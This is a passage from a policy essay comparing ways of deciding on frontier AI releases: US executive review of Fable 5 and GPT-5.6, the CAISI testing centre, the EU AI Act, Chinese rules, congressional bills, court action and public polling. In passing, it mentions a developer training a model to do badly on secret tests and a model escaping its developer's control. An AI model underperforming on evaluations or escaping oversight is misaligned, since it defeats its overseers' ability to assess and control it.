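
In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes their complaint that the administration had shown the framework to a selected group of companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company can therefore plan a release around rules that a smaller competitor has never read. This probably harms small developers of closed models most, whose models the framework may cover. Developers of open models are exempt, but without the text they can't be sure how far the exemption goes or how long it will last.

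There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, since a company could know who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to contest it without learning anything about the tests. The order requires only the benchmarking to be classified, not the voluntary framework.

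CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner reported the same in October. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. No later review has been described in as much detail as those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It isn't publicly known, for example, whether government testers played a part in OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

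### The testing centre

Much of this work depends on CAISI, a very small organisation within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

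Reports of the centre's budget differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, gives an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) gives an "operational budget" of $15 million. Most likely, $10 million is the centre's regular allocation and the larger figure includes money from elsewhere, though the budget may also have changed between Axios' report in July and the AP's in November. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates the centre would need to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan.

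OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against the safeguards of one family of models, GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual allocation.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, less than two weeks after the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would be acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

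The centre's findings have become harder to see. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The Associated Press later wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems too broad, because NIST still lists new guidance, including a draft open for comment until February 2027, and work on a Chinese model that came out in August. The missing findings seem to be mainly those on the leading American models, which the government has been reviewing.

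### Closeness to the president

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. At the time, Trump was reorganising AI policy around a new "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced in early October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

Supporters of the change think, with some reason, that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In June, CAISI could test Fable 5 but had no power of its own to restrict it, and the agencies dealing with the developers sometimes disagreed. A warning that goes straight to the White House is harder for another department to ignore, and a developer would presumably take the centre's requests more seriously if it knew the president might back them.

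Critics fear that political staff will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also exaggerate a fault to punish a company that has annoyed them. Either would be hard to detect while the findings stay secret. Trump also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, so his staff have a reason to welcome favorable findings about a model and doubt unfavorable ones.

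A centre's closeness to the White House is more useful for acting on a finding than for making one. A president can accept a risk on the country's behalf but has no special authority on whether a safeguard blocks 99 or 60 per cent of attacks. A centre that recorded its results before the White House saw them, and later published at least a summary, could keep much of its political influence without letting politics change the results.

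The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a related problem at the NSA, whose director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. Under the paper's proposal, research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a bank could see why it had or hadn't qualified for early access.

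These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't depend on developers' money. The federation admits that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. A bigger weakness is that the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. The plan would make it harder for the NSA to overlook its own errors, but would do less to protect an assessor whose findings displeased the department or the president.

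### Speed, competence and fairness

The government acted quickly. It restricted Fable 5 three days after release and lifted the controls 18 days later. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, though officials had learned of its capabilities before the preview began. But cabinet secretaries and senior executives took part in both negotiations, and they could hardly do so for every model from every developer. We also can't infer from two quick decisions how long a difficult case would take.

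The government's competence is harder to judge. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Amazon found the flaw. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler's testimony doesn't show whether the researchers already held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June. If they did, it's hard to see why the department needed to act so drastically. If they didn't, the department may have acted before its own experts had finished testing.

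Even if both decisions were right, that would be weak evidence of good judgement, because a reviewer who is right only 70 per cent of the time would get two independent cases right 49 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how many attacks the restrictions prevented, or how many software flaws went unrepaired because defenders had lost access to the models.

The difference in how officials treated the two companies looks unfair. Anthropic received a legal order and a threat of prosecution, while OpenAI received a request and had a say in who got its model. There may be innocent reasons for the difference. Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the bypass, and they had some experience by the time they approached OpenAI. But favoritism would produce the same difference. Only published criteria, applied to more than two companies, could separate these explanations.

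On the scoring sheet, executive review as practised in 2026 gets 2 for speed, at least for releases, and 1 for knowledge, because CAISSI runs its own tests but has no public record of finding flaws that developers missed. Incentives also get 1, because the administration fears a serious cyberattack but also wants American companies to win. Independence gets 0 for the testers, who answer to people the president can dismiss, even though the government as a whole showed that it would restrict a powerful company. The right to impose risk gets 1, because an elected president has a better claim than a company's chief executive to impose risks on Americans, but not on foreigners, who appear in the June letter mainly as a threat.

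Executive review scores 0 for accountability. Congress could question Kessler only afterwards, and neither developer had a published standard to cite or any way to appeal. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

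## Decision by a regulator, legislature or court under law

The European Union, China and three American states have laws that cover frontier models, and Congress has several bills. The effect of the statutory process Anthropic asked for in June would depend greatly on which of these it resembled. Nearly all of them require developers to hand over documents, but only some let an official refuse permission, often only after the model is already in use.

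### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

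A developer doesn't need the office's approval to release a model, and the office's main powers apply after release. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then ask the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is formally a request, a company that ignores it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million.

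The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 it proposed amendments, mostly to delay a different set of rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it only has to find withdrawal "necessary and appropriate" to ask for that. A developer could reasonably argue in the EU courts that the more drastic measure needs at least as much evidence. It could also offer binding commitments, and the Commission can close the matter if it accepts them. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market, so the developer could go on selling the model elsewhere and using it to build the next one.

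The American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the RAISE Act dropped that ban.

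ARI points out that state laws of this kind do not guarantee an adequate framework, so a company could comply by following a weak one. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead legislators behind all three laws asked the companies to work together to slow down, writing that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. The request suggests that they recognise the limits of their laws, since they would have had less need to make it if they could order a halt under those laws.

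China requires something close to permission. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company normally files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes the filing to the national office. The James Madison Institute notes that officials can block a launch by withholding acceptance.

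The assessment mostly covers the content of the model's answers. China's cybersecurity standards committee set the pass marks in 2024. In one test, assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The categories include political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass and still be able to help a skilled attacker, and the rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. China has the strongest veto of any of these governments, but it mostly uses it against unacceptable content rather than dangerous capabilities.

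### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It has three tiers of duties, as explained in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026):

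1. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, must publish a report with each new model it deploys and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
2. A company with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. It also needs an outside audit every year and must report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
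3. A company with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on security and evaluation as well as on training, so a company would gain nothing by relabelling its costs. The revenue tests leave a larger gap, because a start-up could spend $5 billion on a model that it used only for its own research and stay in the lowest tier because it had nothing to sell.

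The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would not require anyone to approve a model before release. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute materially to the incident, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

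A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

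Third Way complains that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. An IVO must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the emergency power would not apply if the IVO found a company's safeguards inadequate and the danger was not yet imminent.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft under discussion in the Senate. The draft would put developers under a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators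 were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions.

The Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the Senate talks on AI safety, which stalled partly over who should run the safety tests. Cruz said on 29 September that the two sides still had no agreement, and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators had published no text, so it's hard to say how strong the power to block would have been.

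Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have had a bill in the Senate since September 2025. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) explains that the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing the most powerful AI systems, and would fine companies that failed to comply at least $1 million a day. Its ban on deployment applies only to developers that don't take part, so a developer that handed over everything and then did badly in the tests would not break the ban by deploying.

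The Secure A.I. Development Act is one of two versions of early access that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has tried. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would make developers give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this in effect "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime", because the agency would only offer guidance on the problems it found. The bill has one advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it covers any model that performs well on seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could modify to do so, whatever its size.

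Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). Trump signed the companies' voluntary accord the same day. The bill can still pass, but Warner would now have to secure Senate time for it through the normal procedure, and most legislation needs 60 votes.

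House leaders were not in a hurry either. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action before the elections and warned against rules that would "smother American innovation". Trump had just called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The elections on 3 November did not quickly lead to action, and the Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader draft by the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, was still a draft in December. State legislators were moving faster, with three new bills in California on 7 December.

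The table compares the main regimes. "None" under refusal means no official can stop a model on safety grounds, although a company may still face penalties for failing to file.

| Regime | What the developer files | Who reads it | Power to refuse | Ground | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of a large model, incident reports, documents on demand | AI Office | After release, the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Breach of duties or systemic risk | EU courts |
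| California, New York and Illinois | Safety framework, reports on models and incidents | State officials and the public | None | – | A court decides on any penalty |
| China | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | Before a public launch | Mainly unacceptable content | General administrative law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Framework, audit, reports on models and incidents | Commerce Department, and IVOs for the largest companies | Temporary halt at any stage | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal courts |
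| Senate draft | Possibly proof of reasonable precautions | Commerce Secretary | Before release | Model judged unsafe | Federal court |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Code, data and weights on request | Energy Department | Only for companies that don't take part | Non-compliance | General administrative law |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | Registration and weights, 21 days ahead | NSA | None | – | General administrative law |

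### May the reviewer stop the developer?

Companies and advocacy groups have published designs for a federal law. The most important difference between them is what happens when a reviewer finds a model dangerous. For example, government testers might conclude that a new model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer might disagree.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would let the developer decide whether to release a model. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and could recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. It would still face liability for severe harm, and federal agencies would not use unevaluated models. OpenAI also wants regular outside assessments of internal use and of AI systems that speed up AI research,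 but the assessors could not stop that work either. Leaving these decisions to the developer is in tension with OpenAI's opening argument that the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

Third Way would bar the public release of any model that failed its review. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible as far as possible. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). Third Way prefers neither outright, because CAISI could use secret intelligence more easily but would be closer to the White House, while developers would pay the IVOs.

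ARI's answer depends more on the circumstances. ARI would require every developer's framework to state in advance the conditions for stopping, and says work should halt while the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Named senior officials could also use an emergency power to halt development, internal use or release immediately. In the example, the ordinary rules would probably require the developer to wait, even if no one declared an emergency.

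Anthropic has also moved away from OpenAI's position. It proposed a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology. The two companies compete directly and both have strong commercial reasons to avoid delay, but they disagree about whether a government should be able to block a deployment.

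Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's design concerns the deadline rule, which would let a developer go ahead if CAISI was late. The busier the evaluators were, the more models could be released without a completed review. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year on time and developers submitted fifteen models, five would be released without a completed review, and the rule would not ensure that these were the five safest. Developers would also have little reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget.

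Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, or funding that grows with the number of evaluations. An extension would still protect developers from an agency that stalled forever. It would be more useful if its length depended on what the evaluators had found so far, with more time for a model that had already shown dangerous abilities.

OpenAI has a case for a reviewer that can advise but not veto. A new agency will make mistakes, and if it could block products, each mistake would mean a lost product. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor has real value, and thinks disclosure and liability would work well enough for most risks. They fail for the worst risks, because a court judgment could not undo an engineered epidemic. That suggests giving the reviewer a veto over a short list of catastrophic dangers and only an advisory role on everything else.

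### A court as the first decision maker

Most of these designs use courts to check somebody else's decision. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general instead asked for a court order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. This would have a judge decide whether one company's plan may continue. The request goes further than most of the laws and bills above because it concerns development and not just release.

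To get a court to stop the plan, the state has to show that the company has broken the law or is about to, not just that the plan is too dangerous. To win an order before a full trial, it usually also has to show that it will probably succeed, that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. A catastrophe would be irreparable, but there is little evidence of what a model that doesn't exist yet will do, and courts are reluctant to act on speculation. OpenAI's past accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, would probably support such a case better than forecasts about superintelligence.

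If the state won such an order, someone would have to decide what counts as an independent safeguard and check whether OpenAI had one. A judge could appoint an outside monitor, as American courts have done for prisons and police departments. The monitor would act much like a regulator, but no statute would set its standards, and OpenAI's competitors could carry on as before.

Unlike the executive reviews of 2026, courts hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals, and they can make a company hand over internal emails and its executives answer questions under oath. This evidence might reveal more about a company's safety culture than any framework. But courts can act only after someone sues, and state attorneys general are often politicians seeking election. If several of them could each obtain an order against the same model, a developer would face the problem of multiple vetoes described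 earlier. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing certain kinds of new duties on frontier developers but preserve their general laws, so whether a suit like Florida's survived would depend on the law it was brought under.

The federal designs give courts a smaller role, and they differ over who has to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would continue until it expired unless the company challenged it. Under ARI's plan, the government would have to go to court within 72 hours or lose its order. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would lapse if the court took too long. ARI's plan protects developers better against a hasty or vindictive official, but the government could lose a justified order if its experts needed more than 72 hours to understand the model.

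### Statute or discretion

Had the FRONTIER Act been law in the Fable 5 case, Howard Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk to issue his order. The order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic would have had notice and a chance to fix the flaw before the order, unless the danger was too urgent.

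Under the bill, the company could also have presented its evidence to an official who would have had to answer it. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts under the bill only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic's finding that weaker models could identify the same software flaws would have been a central part of its defence. In June, Anthropic could make that argument only in private talks and on its website.

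The statute might not have been quicker or gentler than the June controls, which lasted 18 days. A provisional order under it could last 45. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Department could avoid that limit by saying that an export control rested on some other ground. Congress could also remove the limit by passing another bill. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a plan to let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous AI systems. If both bills passed in their present form, a developer might not know which department could shut down its model.

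The main drawback of a statute is that it is slow to change. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold by regulation, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no power to lower it. The small but capable Model B in the earlier example would fall outside the bill's emergency power, and only Congress could extend that power to cover it. The EU's law handles this better because the Commission can update the threshold and designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. ARI would likewise have the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

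Definitions also take time. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the American government, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Defining "loss of control" could easily take as long, while a president with discretion could act in an afternoon. But a fast decision is only useful if it is right, and companies find it hard to correct mistakes when they don't know the standard. A reasonable compromise, which both ARI and the FRONTIER Act attempt, is to let officials act quickly in an emergency but make their orders expire quickly.

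The other common objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Khan thinks this would happen more through the tests than through the statute's text. CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements, so the companies could shape what counts as dangerous even under a neutral law. CAISI would also need to hire people from the companies. Khan recommends published methods, independent validation, and rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon staff may move between CAISI and the companies. She also thinks the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to build a market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

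The risk of capture is a poor reason to prefer discretion to binding rules. The White House showed its August framework to selected companies but not to the public, so outsiders couldn't tell who had influenced it. American agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule, accept comments and explain their choices. Large companies still have the most lawyers to write comments, but their rivals and critics can at least read what they submit.

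A federal statute could also leave a gap if it removed state laws too early. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before federal tests and assessors were ready. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but considers it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws. ARI's proposal avoids most of this problem. It would let a company satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well.

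The next table shows how three legal decision makers score on the earlier tests. The scores assume a regulator with clear powers, adequate funding and a duty to publish its reasons, which no American agency yet has for frontier AI.

| Test | Regulator | Legislature | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incentives | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Speed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accountability | 2 | 1 | 2 |
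| Right to impose risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The regulator gets only 1 each for knowledge and independence because a new agency would have no record of finding flaws that developers missed or of refusing powerful companies. A court scores 0 for knowledge because it depends on the experts each side brings. Legislators get 1 for accountability because voters can remove them, but they don't have to explain why a bill never reached a vote.

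Of the three, only a legislature can openly decide on the whole plan. A regulator applies the law to one company or model at a time, and a court decides the case in front of it. Congress could decide that no company should build systems beyond a certain level, or that the benefits justify the risk. It would have the strongest claim to speak for Americans, although many of them have never voted with this question in mind.

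## Giving the public a say

People can elect a legislature, answer a poll, serve on a deliberative panel, vote on a ballot measure, or hold a veto over a plan. A poll can show that a company or government is acting against public opinion, but not whether a safeguard works. A panel can weigh evidence and propose conditions, though it usually only advises. Elections and ballot measures can give or take away authority, but voters can only choose between a few candidates or vote yes or no. A veto can stop a plan, but the public can normally use one only through a body such as a local council.

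### Polls on who should decide

Most polls on AI are about how fast it is advancing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. In that survey, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent were not sure (chart in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, Pew Research Center, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC got almost the same result in October, when 64 per cent chose "too fast" (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

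These answers show that people are uneasy, but they don't show whom people would put in charge. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's survey, 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted the companies. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have distrusted both.

Four other American polls asked more directly who should be in charge: a 2025 Gallup poll, a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

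| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Who should write the rules? (People could choose more than one answer) | Government 54%; companies together 53%; each company for itself 16% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%; states 26%; Congress 24%; president 11%; nobody about 10% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 people | Which level of government should lead on regulation? | Federal 52%; states 15%; not sure 33% |
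| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%; companies 15%; not sure 35% |

The technology industry came first in the Fox News poll only because supporters of government oversight were split among three options, which together got 61 per cent. Verasight's respondents favoured the government over the companies by about three to one, even though the question included an argument for the companies, that they understand the technology better than regulators, but none for the government.

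Verasight carried out its survey during the ban on Fable 5 and asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation. Many people seem to have a view on who should settle such disputes in general but none on a particular case.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, offered respondents a wider choice. Overall, they ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies, but the 15 per cent who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first.

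### How wording moves the answer

Public support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. The clearest example comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters recruited from online panels. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but they preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66 to 21 per cent. A campaigner could therefore honestly report support for the ban as either 63 or 21 per cent.

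Other polls found intermediate or higher support for a pause. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which offered four options for the pace of development, about 30 per cent of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll agreed with a proposal to pause development until guardrails existed and to ban superintelligence outright.

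Support for checks before release is steadier. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. It was highest when the alternative was no regulation and lowest for national security testing, in a question that also mentioned critics' fears about government influence and slower development. Republicans and Democrats broadly agree here. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a survey of Republican voters for ARI in which 71 per cent wanted mandatory testing, 17 per cent voluntary testing and 12 per cent none.

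Public support for a government veto is less clear. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. But the full wording, in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), covers only whether companies must submit their models for review, not whether the government could refuse approval. Verasight found 81 per cent in favour of a power to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". However, its question offered no "not sure" option and didn't specify how large the risk had to be, and every frontier model poses some risk.

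Some questions also push people towards an answer. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it, and 84 per cent agreed. Someone who wanted Congress to study the matter but doubted the risk was serious had no good way to answer.

A fairer way to poll people is to present the opposing arguments first. The University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities of both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but still favoured all five regulatory proposals in its survey. These polls are good evidence that most Americans don't want companies to release powerful models unchecked. However, a decision maker can't use them to settle whether to accept a one-in-a-million risk, because none of the questions covered that.

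### Panels that hear the evidence

A deliberative poll is designed to find out what people would think if they knew more. A representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. The best designs also survey a control group that doesn't take part, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of current news. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law for Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, with control groups of 273 and 67.

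Hearing evidence can make people more willing to accept AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled experiment in which people considered the use of AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and help with parole decisions. They became more supportive overall as they learned about these uses.

A second exercise, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, brought together 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025 to discuss AI agents. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses, but were open to those uses with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the exercise. An earlier forum on chatbots, which Meta organised with Stanford, involved 1,545 people from four countries.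 According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), the views of people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved closer together.

These exercises were about products most people can picture. We can't assume that people who accept a shopping agent with safeguards would also accept a small chance of a catastrophe.

Citizens' assemblies usually involve fewer people and ask them to write proposals. In the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on topics such as privacy, transparency and human control. The EPFL AI Center says the selection began with 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. A separate survey of 734 residents gave a broader picture of opinion.

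A panel of 40 people is more useful for the reasons it gives than as a measure of public opinion. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would approve a plan after hearing the evidence. A randomly chosen panel of 40 would still have a majority against the plan about 7 per cent of the time, and would split evenly about another 6 per cent of the time. With 500 people, the chance of a majority against the plan would be negligible.

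The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, covers far more countries. In each round of its Global Dialogues, it surveys about 1,000 people from around 70 countries, who explain their views through an AI-enabled interface. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people, while its *Democracy and AI* reports six with over 10,000. The lower number is more consistent with rounds of 1,000. In one result, 58 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. While 55 per cent trusted chatbots, only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them.

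The published accounts of these exercises mention no government or company that had promised to follow the results. The Swiss organisers hoped their report would be a "compass" for policymakers, and the Stanford lab hoped companies would use its findings when designing products. A simple improvement would be to require the developer or regulator to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any refusal.

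### Elections and ballot measures

An election gives the winner authority, but voters choose between candidates who differ on many issues. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, so it would be hard to read a national result as a verdict on a safety plan. Individual races are not much easier to interpret. Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 after political groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the race, according to the Center for AI Safety. The result doesn't show how many people based their vote on AI.

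A ballot measure puts one question to voters. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so even that vote was not purely about nuclear safety.

The United States has no national referendum, but California and many other states let citizens put laws to a vote. Developers can use this route too, as OpenAI did in January 2026 when it and the advocacy group Common Sense Media merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. A ballot measure could work for a lasting rule, such as requiring companies to get permission before publishing a powerful model's weights. It would work badly for deciding on a single release, because voters can't add conditions or change their answer when a new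 test result arrives.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

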